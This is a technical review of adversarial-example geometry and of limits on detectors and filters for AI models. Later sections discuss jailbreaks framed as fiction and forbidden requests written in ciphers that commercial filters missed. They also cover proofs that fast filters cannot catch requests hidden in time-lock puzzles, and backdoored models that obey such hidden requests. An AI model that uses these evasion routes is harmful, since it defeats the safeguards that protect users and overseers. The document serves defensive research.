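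"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" describes two phases of training. The decision boundary first moves close to the surface on which normal images lie ("clinging"), then develops shallow bulges that put each training image on the correct side ("dimpling"). In the paper's experiment with a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly and then leveled off, as this account predicts.

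In this picture, an attacker only needs to move a cat image a tiny step straight down off the sheet, not across it to the dogs, which may be far away. This would also explain why adversarial changes look like noise rather than like a dog.

Shamir and colleagues then measured the distances on real images. They approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. They ran an attack without restrictions, then only along the surface, then only at right angles to it. Attacks along the surface had to move the image about four to six times as far as unrestricted ones, and attacks at right angles needed almost no extra distance.

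Much of this difference may come from how many directions the attacker can use. Suppose the classifier's score is roughly linear near an image, with gradient g in n dimensions. The shortest step that changes the score by s has length s/|g|. If the attacker can use only k of the n dimensions, the shortest step has length s/|gₖ|, where gₖ is the part of g in those dimensions. If the direction of g is unrelated to those dimensions, |gₖ| is about |g|√(k/n), so the step is about √(n/k) times as long.

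| Images | Surface dimensions (k) | Pixel values (n) | √(n/k) | Measured, along the surface | Measured, off the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 784 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 3,072 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 1.02 |

The last two columns give the distance as a multiple of the unrestricted distance. Attacks along the surface were harder than the number of dimensions predicts only on CIFAR-10. Shamir and colleagues compared the direction of unrestricted attacks with that of a random change, and again only the CIFAR-10 attacks pointed farther off the surface. Attacks on Stutz and colleagues' letters point almost straight off the surface, but a random change would too, because the surface has only six dimensions out of 784.

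These experiments therefore show that adversarial images leave the surface, but they are weak evidence that training makes networks especially vulnerable in directions off the surface. Shamir and colleagues' simulations are better evidence. In one, the surface was two-dimensional in a space of only three dimensions, and the gradient still pointed almost straight off it.

The autoencoder's surface is also only a very rough fit to the photos. On average, a CIFAR-10 photo and its reconstruction were 7.88 apart, while an unrestricted attack needed a step of only about 0.30. If that step is at right angles to the existing error, the distance from the surface rises from 7.88 to 7.886, an increase too small for any detector to use.

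### Stronger attacks along the surface

Xiao and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that on-manifold attacks succeed more often. One of their methods, like that of Stutz and colleagues, alters a generative model's compressed representation of an image. They tested it on standard networks and on networks given adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled ordinary adversarial examples to the training data. The table shows the share of images that each network classified correctly under attack.

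| Images and training | Ordinary attack | Attack through a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet, standard | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 38.9% | 7.2% |

On standard networks the two attacks were about equally effective, with the ordinary one slightly stronger on MNIST and ImageNet. The attack through the generative model was far stronger only on networks trained to resist the ordinary attack. It also had the advantage of being able to change the pixels by any amount. Some of the altered images may no longer have belonged to their original class, even though the generators were class-specific.

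Their second method does limit the size of the change. They found the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 training images of a class vary most, which they treated as running along the surface, and the 500 in which the images vary least. A standard network's accuracy fell to 12% when the attack used the directions of most variation and to 22% when it used those of least variation.

This is compatible with the results of Shamir and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues compared 500 directions along the surface with 500 that leave it, whereas Shamir and colleagues compared 128 with the remaining 2,944. A typical direction along the surface may be at least as useful to an attacker as one that leaves it, but far more directions leave it, so an attacker who can use all directions will usually end up off the surface.

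In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) call high-variance directions on-manifold and low-variance ones off-manifold. They argue that a classifier needs off-manifold directions when on-manifold ones don't fully separate the classes. For example, wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The classifier then also needs to check for a beak, a feature that varies little.

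Haldar and colleagues proved for two simple types of model that training learns the low-variance features much more slowly than the high-variance ones. The number of training steps grows with (σ₁/σ₂)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations in the high- and low-variance directions. A ratio of 10 therefore means about 100 times as many steps. A developer who stops when accuracy looks good gets a classifier that relies too heavily on wing length and has a badly placed boundary in the other directions. Overlap along the surface therefore makes the classifier vulnerable to changes that move an input off the surface.

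Haldar and colleagues' theory predicts that very long training should make a network more robust, even without adversarial examples. It did so on MNIST, clothing and CIFAR-10 images. After 4,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, a network classified about 60% of images correctly under attack, compared with 0% in earlier reports of standard training. This figure may be too high because they used only one gradient-based attack, and an extremely confident network can leave such an attack with almost no gradient to follow. The improvement also vanished in networks with batch normalization, a common component that rescales activations during training.

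### Squiggles

All these studies of real images share two problems. The learned surface is only an approximation, and a large change along it might change the correct label. Kindermans and Staats designed the Squiggles data set to avoid both. Each image is a 60-by-60-pixel drawing of a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a list of random numbers and checks for crossings. Changing those numbers moves the image along the exact surface, and the program can recompute the correct label each time.

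A network trained on 66 million of these images classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. The most effective attack along the surface reduced this to 94.8%. An attack that changed the pixels in ways that were very hard to see reduced it to 12.86%.

Larger changes along the surface eventually stopped helping the attacker. Many changed the correct label, and others made the image easier to classify. The remaining errors tended to involve curves that people also find ambiguous.

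Kindermans and Staats then trained a network on images with random pixel noise, which thickens the surface to include small pixel changes. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%, which suggests that most of the original weakness came from inputs leaving the surface.

Squiggles offers the clearest evidence that most adversarial errors lie off the surface, at least for a classifier with almost unlimited training data. When trained on about 33,000 images, the same network was only 89% accurate without an attack. Real classifiers rarely have 66 million perfectly labelled examples of a single task, so they probably make more errors on the surface. This may be another reason Xiao and colleagues' on-manifold attacks did so well.

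### Measurements from 2026

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found, in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, that adversarial examples lie close to normal images in many directions, contrary to an early theory that they were rare pockets of error scattered around the space. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they looked for the shortest change that altered a network's answer, then the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on, for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and it was usually short between these directions too. With a standard network, the changes became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction.

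At most d perpendicular directions can run along a d-dimensional surface. If Pope and colleagues' main estimate of 13 to 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 is about right, many of these 50 directions must lead at least partly off the surface. But other methods gave estimates of up to 96 dimensions, and if the surface has that many, all 50 directions could run along it.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined everything that a network confidently accepts as, say, a cat. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was over 90% confident. They then measured how many directions these images varied in, using the participation ratio

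(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance in direction j. If the variance is equal in m directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is m. For real photos of a class it was about 10. For the images that the network accepted it was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, and most of them looked like static.

The starting noise accounts for some of this, because it varies in every direction and the search stopped as soon as the network was confident. It can't account for all of it, because the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250 with the same kind of starting noise. Across 18 networks, a lower ratio went with better resistance to attack. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept an enormous number of images that no person would, and that nearly all of these are far from any natural photo. They add that leaving the surface can't fully explain adversarial examples, because Stutz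 and colleagues found some on it.

*GeoDetect* (2026) revives the idea of detecting attacks by distance and applies it to models that process images and text together. It assumes that normal activations lie within a distance α of a surface, and argues that adversarial ones lie at least a larger distance γ away. In its analysis, the best attack multiplies the activations in each direction by λ/(λ + σ²), where σ² is the normal variance in that direction and λ is a positive constant. With λ = 1, a direction with a variance of 9 shrinks to a tenth of its size, while one with a variance of 0.01 keeps 99%. The attacked activations are therefore unusually strong in directions where normal data hardly vary, and experiments confirmed this pattern. But the formula describes only one form of attack, and an attacker who also tried to stay close to the surface would produce different activations.

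### What a perfect distance detector would miss

Learning the surface may be easier than the failed defenses suggested. In general, the error in estimating a distribution on a k-dimensional surface shrinks like N^(−1/k), where N is the sample size. With k = 20, halving the error takes about a million times as much data. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Shen, Hsieh and He, 2026) proves that diffusion models, a common type of image generator, can learn the shape of a sufficiently smooth surface at a much faster rate than this, before they learn how the data are distributed along it.

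But even if we knew the surface exactly, measuring distance from it would not reveal errors that lie on it. Their distance is zero, just like a normal image's, so no threshold can separate them. In the Squiggles experiment, a perfect distance detector would have stopped nearly all of the pixel attacks, but an attacker could still have found a wrong answer for about one image in twenty. That would be a major improvement for a system that has to resist attacks on a particular image, but it would do little against an attacker who can choose which image to start from.

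### The counterpart in text

A string of gibberish that makes a language model obey a harmful request is a fairly close counterpart to an off-manifold adversarial image. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that for any token, an exponentially large number of gibberish sequences would make the model likely to produce it next. Most of these sequences should be far from ordinary text, and a measure such as perplexity can detect them.

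A fluent, plainly worded harmful request lies on the surface of normal text, much as an on-manifold adversarial example lies on the surface of normal data. However, the model may well recognize the request as harmful and correctly refuse it. The request is then more like an ordinary photo of something the developer would prefer to keep out. The distance detector still misses it, but the model's training has led it to refuse.

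The closer counterpart is a fluent request that the model misjudges, for example because the sender has presented it as a scene in a novel. The condition about labels applies here too, so the reworded request must still ask for something dangerous. A novelist may need only a convincing scene with no working details, and a model that helps with that has made no mistake. The Squiggles program could check this condition automatically, but with text somebody has to judge whether the request is still dangerous.

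If these errors behave like the on-manifold errors in Stutz and colleagues' images, training the model or a guard model on more varied examples should reduce them. This is tentative because the evidence comes from small images of letters, digits and clothes.

Attackers also have less reason to leave the surface when the input is text. A jailbreak rarely has to stay close to an original prompt, so it matters little that an attack along the surface has to move several times as far as one that leaves it.

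## Can a detector be weaker than the model it protects?

Developers would like a detector to be simpler than the model it protects, because a filter that needed as much computation as the model would roughly double the computation for every answer. Detection also seems like the easier task, since noticing that someone has tampered with a picture seems easier than recognizing what it shows despite the tampering. One result limits how much easier detection can be, and another limits how little computation a detector can use. Neither assumes anything about the shape of the data.

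### From a detector to a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) considers a system that either labels an input or rejects it, such as an ordinary classifier with a distance detector in front of it. The system is robust for a picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the same label or rejects the input. A system that rejects everything isn't robust, because it never labels x.

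Tramèr turns any such system into a classifier that never rejects an input. The classifier takes an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, and follows three steps.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and use the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the attacker reached x̂ by moving x at most ε/2. Any input x′ that the search examines is at most ε/2 from x̂, so by the triangle inequality

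d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust up to distance ε, so it either rejects x′ or labels it correctly, and the search can't return a wrong label. The search always returns a label because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. A detector that is robust for 90% of pictures at distance ε therefore gives a classifier that is robust for at least 90% of them at distance ε/2.

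The factor of two comes from requiring that the attacker's step away from x and the classifier's step back add up to at most ε. For example, suppose cats sit at 0 on a line and dogs at 10, and the detector accepts only points within 1 of either. The detector is robust at a distance of 8, so the classifier searches within 4 of its input. If an attacker moves a cat to 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8 and finds only cats. If the attacker moves the cat to 6, the classifier searches from 2 to 10 and finds only dogs, so it mislabels the cat.

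Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender sends each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

Tramèr also proves the reverse. One can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. If an altered picture got past this detector with a wrong label, every input within ε/2 of it would have the same wrong label. That would include the point halfway back to x, but the classifier labels that point correctly, so no such picture can get past. However, the detector also rejects unaltered pictures on which the classifier isn't robust.

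### A classifier nobody can run

The search in the second step makes the classifier too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and trying two settings for each would mean checking about 10⁹²⁵ images. Faster searches exist, but when the detector is a neural network, none is guaranteed to find an input it accepts.

Human vision already suggests that robust classification is possible. Tramèr's result shows how to turn a specific robust detector into a specific robust classifier without more training data. If lack of data is the main obstacle to robustness, that classifier would be a breakthrough even though it would take too much computation to run.

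There is some evidence that robustness is limited more by data than by computation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the training images, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalizing to new images. Researchers have also proved that, for one artificial task, robustness requires more data however much computation is available. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would help with real images.

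### What fourteen detectors implied

The reduction gives a quick check on published results. For each of 14 detectors, Tramèr compared the reported robustness at some distance ε with that of the best known classifier at ε/2. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than the best known one, usually by a wide margin.

One of the 12 was the Mahalanobis detector that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018. Its results implied that a classifier could be at least 81% accurate on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 10/255. The most accurate known classifier reached 59%.

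Some papers reported only error rates, so Tramèr used a cautious bound:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + miss rate + ordinary error rate)

For one CIFAR-10 detector published in 2021, this gives an accuracy of 1 − (0.20 + 0.19 + 0.05) = 56%, compared with 10% for the best known classifier at half the distance. The same detector supposedly resisted changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace a 3 with an ordinary 8.

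The most likely explanation is that the evaluations were too easy. Most of the papers report results only on fixed attacks, which were designed without the detector in mind, and others used adaptive attacks that were probably too weak. Later researchers broke many of these detectors. Tramèr treats results on fixed attacks as estimates of worst-case performance, though some of the researchers may not have meant them that way. The comparison is therefore a reason to doubt that the reported figures would hold against an adaptive attacker, but the detectors may still catch the attacks on which their developers tested them.

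Results with a mathematical guarantee fit the theory closely. One certified classifier had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% against changes of 8/255. At twice those distances, their accuracies were 33% and 32%. Letting a system reject inputs seems to double the distance it can withstand, with little other effect.

### Does the reduction apply to text?

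The proof needs a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements between two texts gives such a distance, so the reduction can apply to text. Suppose an AI agent reads emails that each have one correct response, and a detector catches every harmful alteration of up to 50 token edits. The reduction then gives a second agent that responds correctly after any alteration of up to 25 token edits, but this agent is far too slow to run.

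Some natural measures of an attack's size don't work. For example, suppose an attack can insert only one passage, and we measure its size by the passage's length. The triangle inequality fails because two short passages inserted in different parts of an email don't combine into one short passage. Tramèr points out the same problem for adversarial patches, which are small altered areas in a picture.

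Jailbreaks are a worse fit, because they don't have to stay close to an original prompt. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that harmful output is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on ε. Without a limit, the definition of robustness makes no sense, because every real image of a dog would count as an altered image of a cat, and the detector would have to reject it or label it a cat.

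A filter that only blocks or passes prompts also has no third option, such as abstaining, for the reduction to remove. Blocking is the correct label for a jailbreak, so detecting a jailbreak and classifying it correctly are the same task. The reduction therefore has little bearing on jailbreaks, though it is relevant to instructions planted in a document.

Rando and colleagues report that the original tests of several defenses for language models also overestimated their robustness. They found that people still wrote stronger jailbreaks than automated methods could find, so a detector that passes an automated test may fail against a patient human.

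### Filters that run faster than the model

The second result is about filters that read a prompt before the model does. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) assumes that the filter uses much less compute than the model. This is realistic, because a filter as capable as the model would need a lot of compute, and the developer could then use it as the model instead.

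Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that is quick to create but takes about t steps of computation to open. Each step needs the result of the one before, so using more processors doesn't help. The best-known version requires squaring a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two secret primes. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but cryptographers have looked for one for decades. (A large enough quantum computer could find the primes and open the puzzle quickly.)

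Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a revised version of the paper, state the theorem roughly as follows. There is a constant c between 0 and 1 such that, for every language model M that takes about t steps per token and every sufficiently varied source G of innocent prompts, there exist another source of prompts G′ and a modified model M′ with three properties:

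- For each harmful request on a given list, G′ can produce prompts to which M′ responds almost exactly as M responds to the request itself.
- M′ and M behave identically on nearly all prompts from G.
- If the puzzle is secure, no filter that takes far fewer than tᶜ steps can distinguish the two sources much better than chance.

In the proof, a prompt from G′ hides a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle that looks like part of the natural variation among innocent prompts. M′ can run long enough to solve the puzzle, but the filter can't. A fast filter that could spot these prompts could also quickly distinguish a puzzle from random data, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle is secure.

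This defeats every detector fast enough to fall under the theorem, including one that measures distance from reference data. If recall exceeds the false positive rate by at most δ at every threshold, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + δ, or 0.51 when δ = 0.01.

M′ nearly always distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, so their distributions must be almost completely separate. Statistical overlap therefore isn't what stops a filter, which could also tell them apart given enough time.

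### What the theorem does not cover

In the theorem, Ball and colleagues modify an arbitrary model to produce M′, which is designed to look for locked messages and obey them. They concede in the 2025 version that this behavior may be contrived. The theorem doesn't imply that any particular deployed model has this flaw, so the title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is stronger than the proof supports.

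Ball and colleagues reply that a filter from an outside party, such as a regulator, has to work for models that party can't inspect internally. One bad model is enough to show that no fast filter works for all of them. They also point out that weaknesses in cryptography often look artificial until someone exploits them. In 2016, for example, a thief used a seemingly contrived flaw to take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

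An experiment described in Quanta Magazine gives practical support for their concern. Researchers wrote forbidden requests in a cipher. The filters of several commercial chatbots couldn't decode the requests, but the models decoded and answered them. The models needed no special modification, although the cipher was far simpler than a time-lock puzzle and a better filter could learn to decode it.

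The theorem's first property also limits its reach, because M′ treats the hidden request as M would treat it in plain words. If M refuses, M′ almost always refuses too. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for a developer who relies on a filter to make an unsafe model safe, but less so for one whose model reliably refuses harmful requests.

The theorem also requires a very large gap in computation between the filter and the model. If t is a trillion and c is one half, tᶜ is only a million. A filter that always uses 1% of the model's computation would take 10 billion steps, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem therefore doesn't prove Ball and colleagues' conclusion that resources for safety must at least match those for capability. That conclusion may still be right in practice, since every known method of opening the puzzle takes a number of steps proportional to t.

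Finally, G has to be varied enough for a puzzle to pass unnoticed, so a service that accepts only a short list of fixed questions is safe from this attack.

Ball and colleagues also prove a stronger version, in which even a filter with more computation than the model fails if the model shares a secret with the attacker. This setup is similar to the hidden backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues.

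### Remedies

The two results leave different ways out.

| Remedy | Tramèr's reduction | Ball and colleagues' theorems |
|---|---|---|
| More computation for the detector | May not help if data are the obstacle | Helps with prompts if the filter can keep up with the model |
| Access to the model's activations | No escape, since the proof covers detectors that use them | Outside the theorems |
| Checks on outputs | No escape, since withholding an answer is a form of rejection | Works when harm is easy to recognize |

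*Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of guard models that screen inputs and outputs, cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but the extra computation added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic later reduced this added cost to about 1%.

Developers save much of this computation with a cascade, in which a fast detector screens everything and passes only suspicious items to a more capable one. The second detector never receives what the first one misses, so the theorem on fast filters applies to the first. Sending a random sample of unflagged prompts to the second detector would reveal some of these misses, but most of them would still get through.

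In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) are more hopeful about extra computation. They construct a task where, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who computes more after seeing the input can withstand attackers who defeat every fixed model trained with similar resources. The task is artificial, but they also cite experiments in which reasoning models became more robust when they used more computation on each query. A guard model that reasons at length about a suspicious prompt may therefore be more robust than one that reads it once.

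They also prove that for any classification task learnable with modest resources, a large enough advantage in resources lets at least one side win. Either an attacker with resources S can fool every defender with far less than √S, while the defender flags its inputs about as often as normal ones, or a defender with resources S can withstand every attacker with far less than √S. If S is a trillion, √S is a million. The theorem doesn't determine which side wins when their resources are closer than this.

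A detector that reads the model's activations can close the gap with less compute, because it can avoid repeating the model's work. A model that decodes a hidden request has to represent it somehow to act on it, and a detector can read that representation without decoding the request itself. The detector may have to read activations throughout the answer, because the model may not have decoded any of the request by the end of the prompt.

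The early evidence is encouraging. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combined a small guard model with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the main model's activations. On conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combination was more robust than the small guard model alone and used a hundredth of the computation. Both systems refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The combination did better partly because a probe and a separate guard model are less likely to make the same mistakes than two separate guard models are.

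*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a study in which probes were a stronger defense than separate language models against enciphered prompts in particular, as we would expect from this argument. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a monitor that does more computation only when its first answer is uncertain. It was often as accurate as the full version and used slightly more computation than a linear probe.

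These probes learn from labelled examples of harm, so they are more like guard models than distance detectors. The theorem doesn't rule out detection from activations, but it also doesn't guarantee that the activations of harmful requests will lie far from those of normal ones.

Checking outputs works well when a harmful answer is recognizable, such as plain instructions for a weapon, even if the request was well hidden. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can fail when the harm is hard to judge, even if the filter has more computation than the model. Their proof constructs both a model and a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access. They give the more ordinary example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs.

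Even when harm is recognizable, high scores for output filters may be misleading. Researchers often use a language model as a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues warn that a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because it blocks the answers the judge would count as harmful and misses the same harmful answers the judge misses.

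## How well do distance detectors separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts?

The first distance detectors for jailbreaks were perplexity filters. In 2023, a common automated attack added a string of gibberish to a harmful request. Nearly 90% of these strings had a perplexity above 1,000, according to measurements cited by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) in *Breaking the Assumptions*. The filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* caught every machine-made prompt in its test, but flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. It let through every plainly worded harmful request, because its threshold was set at the highest perplexity of any such request in a test collection. By 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* described perplexity filters as likely to work only on attacks that people can't read.

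Newer detectors compare the meanings of prompts or the activations they produce. Three such detectors from 2026 have very good reported results, but each result depends a lot on which jailbreaks and ordinary prompts were used in the test.

### Trust the Typical

Ganguly and colleagues built a detector, T3, that learns only from safe prompts. They hypothesize that nearly all safe prompts fall within a region called the typical set, and that harmful prompts fall outside it.

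1. Three text encoders, which are networks that turn a text into numbers reflecting its meaning, each convert the prompt into a point. T3 scales every point to the same distance from the origin.
2. For each encoder, T3 computes four statistics about the point's neighborhood.
3. This gives 12 numbers per prompt. A density model, fitted only to the 12 numbers of safe prompts, turns them into a score.

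The first two statistics use a ball around each reference prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbor among the other reference prompts. "Precision" is 1 if the new prompt falls inside at least one ball and 0 if it doesn't. "Density" counts how many balls it falls inside, divided by a constant. The other two use a ball around the new prompt, which reaches its k-th nearest neighbor among the other *new* prompts. "Recall" is the share of reference prompts inside this ball, and "coverage" is 1 if there are any. (Here "precision" and "recall" don't have their usual meanings.)

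Ganguly and colleagues used about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions and chats as reference data. For the density model, they tried both a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the data.

To motivate the method, they compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Straight-line distance from the mean of the safe texts had an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.944. But in their main tests, on six collections of toxic and hateful text, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.73.

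T3 did far better on the same six collections. Its boundary version had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.99, higher than every guard model in the comparison, though Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, narrowly beat it on one collection. The boundary version also scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on policy violations in five fields, such as computer code and human resources, and around 0.98 on harmful prompts in more than a dozen languages.

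### Jailbreak scores

The results were much more mixed on six collections that Ganguly and colleagues classify as adversarial prompts and jailbreaks. For each collection, the table shows the result for the better version of T3 and the best result among the guard models and commercial moderation services.

| Collection | Mahalanobis AUROC | T3 AUROC | Best guard model or service | T3's recall at 5% false positives |
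|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 84% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 55% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 41% |
| HarmBench | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 42% |
| BeaverTails | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 22% |
| XSTest | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 19% |

T3 beat every guard model on the first two collections and lost on the other four. It did best on AdvBench, which consists of plainly worded harmful requests. Attackers build jailbreaks from such requests, but the requests aren't strictly jailbreaks themselves.

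The last column assumes that FPR@95 is the share of harmful prompts that get through when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. This is the usual meaning in OOD research and probably what the paper measured. The paper defines FPR@95 differently, as the share of safe prompts flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones, but its numbers don't fit that definition. In one test with 250 safe prompts and 46 jailbreaks, the figure is 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but not a whole number out of 250. The results would be no more reassuring under the paper's definition, since catching 95% of the harmful prompts in XSTest would mean flagging 81% of the safe ones.

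Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on five of the six collections, so most of these harmful requests were closer to the center of the safe prompts than a typical safe prompt was. This is probably because safe prompts vary widely in length and subject, which puts a short, simple instruction near the center whatever it asks for. For a similar reason, a model trained on CIFAR-10 photos assigned high densities to images of house numbers.

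T3 gets around this problem with its neighborhood statistics, but two of them, recall and coverage, depend on which other new prompts it receives, so T3 may perform worse in use. In a benchmark, hundreds of similar harmful prompts arrive together, so each has close neighbors and a small ball that contains few or no reference prompts. A single attack among thousands of ordinary prompts would have a much larger ball. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two statistics, AUROCs on four collections fell from above 0.99 to between 0.95 and 0.97, and the share in the FPR@95 column rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. These figures may better indicate how T3 would perform in a service where attacks are rare.

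### Do jailbreaks have to look strange?

Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition, because they "must deviate from natural language patterns" to exploit a model's weaknesses. If this were true, a good enough model of normal language would detect every jailbreak, including kinds not yet invented.

Pratap and colleagues tested the literal version of this claim by applying a perplexity filter, at five thresholds, to 100 jailbreaks collected mostly from public forums and repositories. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, one for each combination of jailbreak, threshold and the study's six language models.

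The zero is less surprising given that Pratap and colleagues chose to study jailbreaks whose perplexity is in the range of ordinary text. It doesn't measure how common such jailbreaks are. But working counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that jailbreaks must deviate from ordinary prompts, and two of the six models complied with many of these prompts when they had no defense.

Fluent jailbreaks could still differ from ordinary prompts in meaning, because they can ask for things that ordinary users rarely ask for, and T3's encoders measure meaning rather than fluency. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on the 46 jailbreaks mentioned above, which were worded to resemble innocent study questions, and found an AUROC of 0.98. They suggest that the prompts still express harmful intent in unusual ways. The high AUROC gives some support to a difference in meaning, but 46 prompts from a single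 source may also share a style that has little to do with intent.

T3 failed when the reference data contained the material it was supposed to catch. In one test, the "safe" examples were the answers that people had preferred in a collection of paired chatbot responses, and the harmful examples were the answers they had rejected. Many preferred answers were themselves toxic, and the two answers in a pair sometimes differed by a single word. No method did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 works when safe and harmful content occupy separate regions and fails when they overlap, so a developer has to choose the reference data carefully. (An appendix lists this same collection among the sources of reference data for the main tests.)

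Under the weaker claim, how well detection works has to be tested, because whether a harmful request is unusual depends on what the service's other users ask. For example, questions about toxic gases are rare in a general collection of instructions but common on a website for chemistry students.

### Averages and single prompts

Ganguly and colleagues also prove that if harmful prompts follow a different distribution from safe ones, their average coverage will be lower, given enough data. This holds even if the two kinds of prompt occur in exactly the same places and differ only in how often they occur there.

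The theorem is about averages over many prompts, but a detector has to judge one prompt at a time. If there are as many new prompts as reference prompts and k is 1, coverage is 1 whenever the nearest prompt of either kind is a reference prompt. When the new prompts are safe, this happens half the time.

Now suppose all the new prompts are harmful. Half come from places where safe prompts are half as dense as harmful ones, and half from places where safe prompts are one and a half times as dense. The probability that the nearest prompt is a reference prompt is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 in the first case and 1.5/2.5 = 3/5 in the second. The average is about 47%, compared with 50% for safe prompts.

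With about 900 harmful prompts, a gap of this size would be twice the standard error, enough to conclude that the distributions probably differ. But coverage is nearly useless for classifying a single prompt, since it is 0 for 53% of harmful prompts and 50% of safe ones. Even with a better statistic, no detector's recall could exceed its false positive rate by more than 25 percentage points, because the total variation distance in this example is 0.25.

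Another theorem is more relevant to detection. If a share α of harmful prompts lies where safe prompts never occur, the average precision of all harmful prompts approaches 1 − α as the reference sample grows, while that of safe prompts approaches 1. In the limit, T3 could therefore identify each harmful prompt in that share individually. But the theorem assumes that these prompts are separate from safe ones, which is the point in question. It gives no guarantee for the remaining 1 − α and no estimate of how large the reference sample must be.

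### Following a prompt through the layers

T3 examines a prompt without looking inside the model that will answer it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks the prompt through that model's layers. Its detector, MTK, uses 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. The malicious ones are plain harmful requests, so the developer needs no jailbreak examples.

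1. MTK records the activations at the last token of each reference prompt, at every layer.
2. When a new prompt arrives, MTK sorts all 1,600 reference prompts at each layer by their distance from it. It notes the positions of the ten nearest benign prompts in this list and averages them.
3. This gives one number per layer. An isolation forest, fitted to the numbers of benign prompts, scores how unusual the whole sequence is. An isolation forest splits the data at random again and again, and an unusual item tends to end up alone after only a few splits.

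If m_j malicious prompts are nearer than the j-th nearest benign one, that benign prompt is in position j + m_j. The average over the k nearest benign prompts is therefore

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ m_j

With k = 10, r is 5.5 when the ten nearest reference prompts are all benign. If 20 malicious prompts are nearer than any benign one, r is 25.5.

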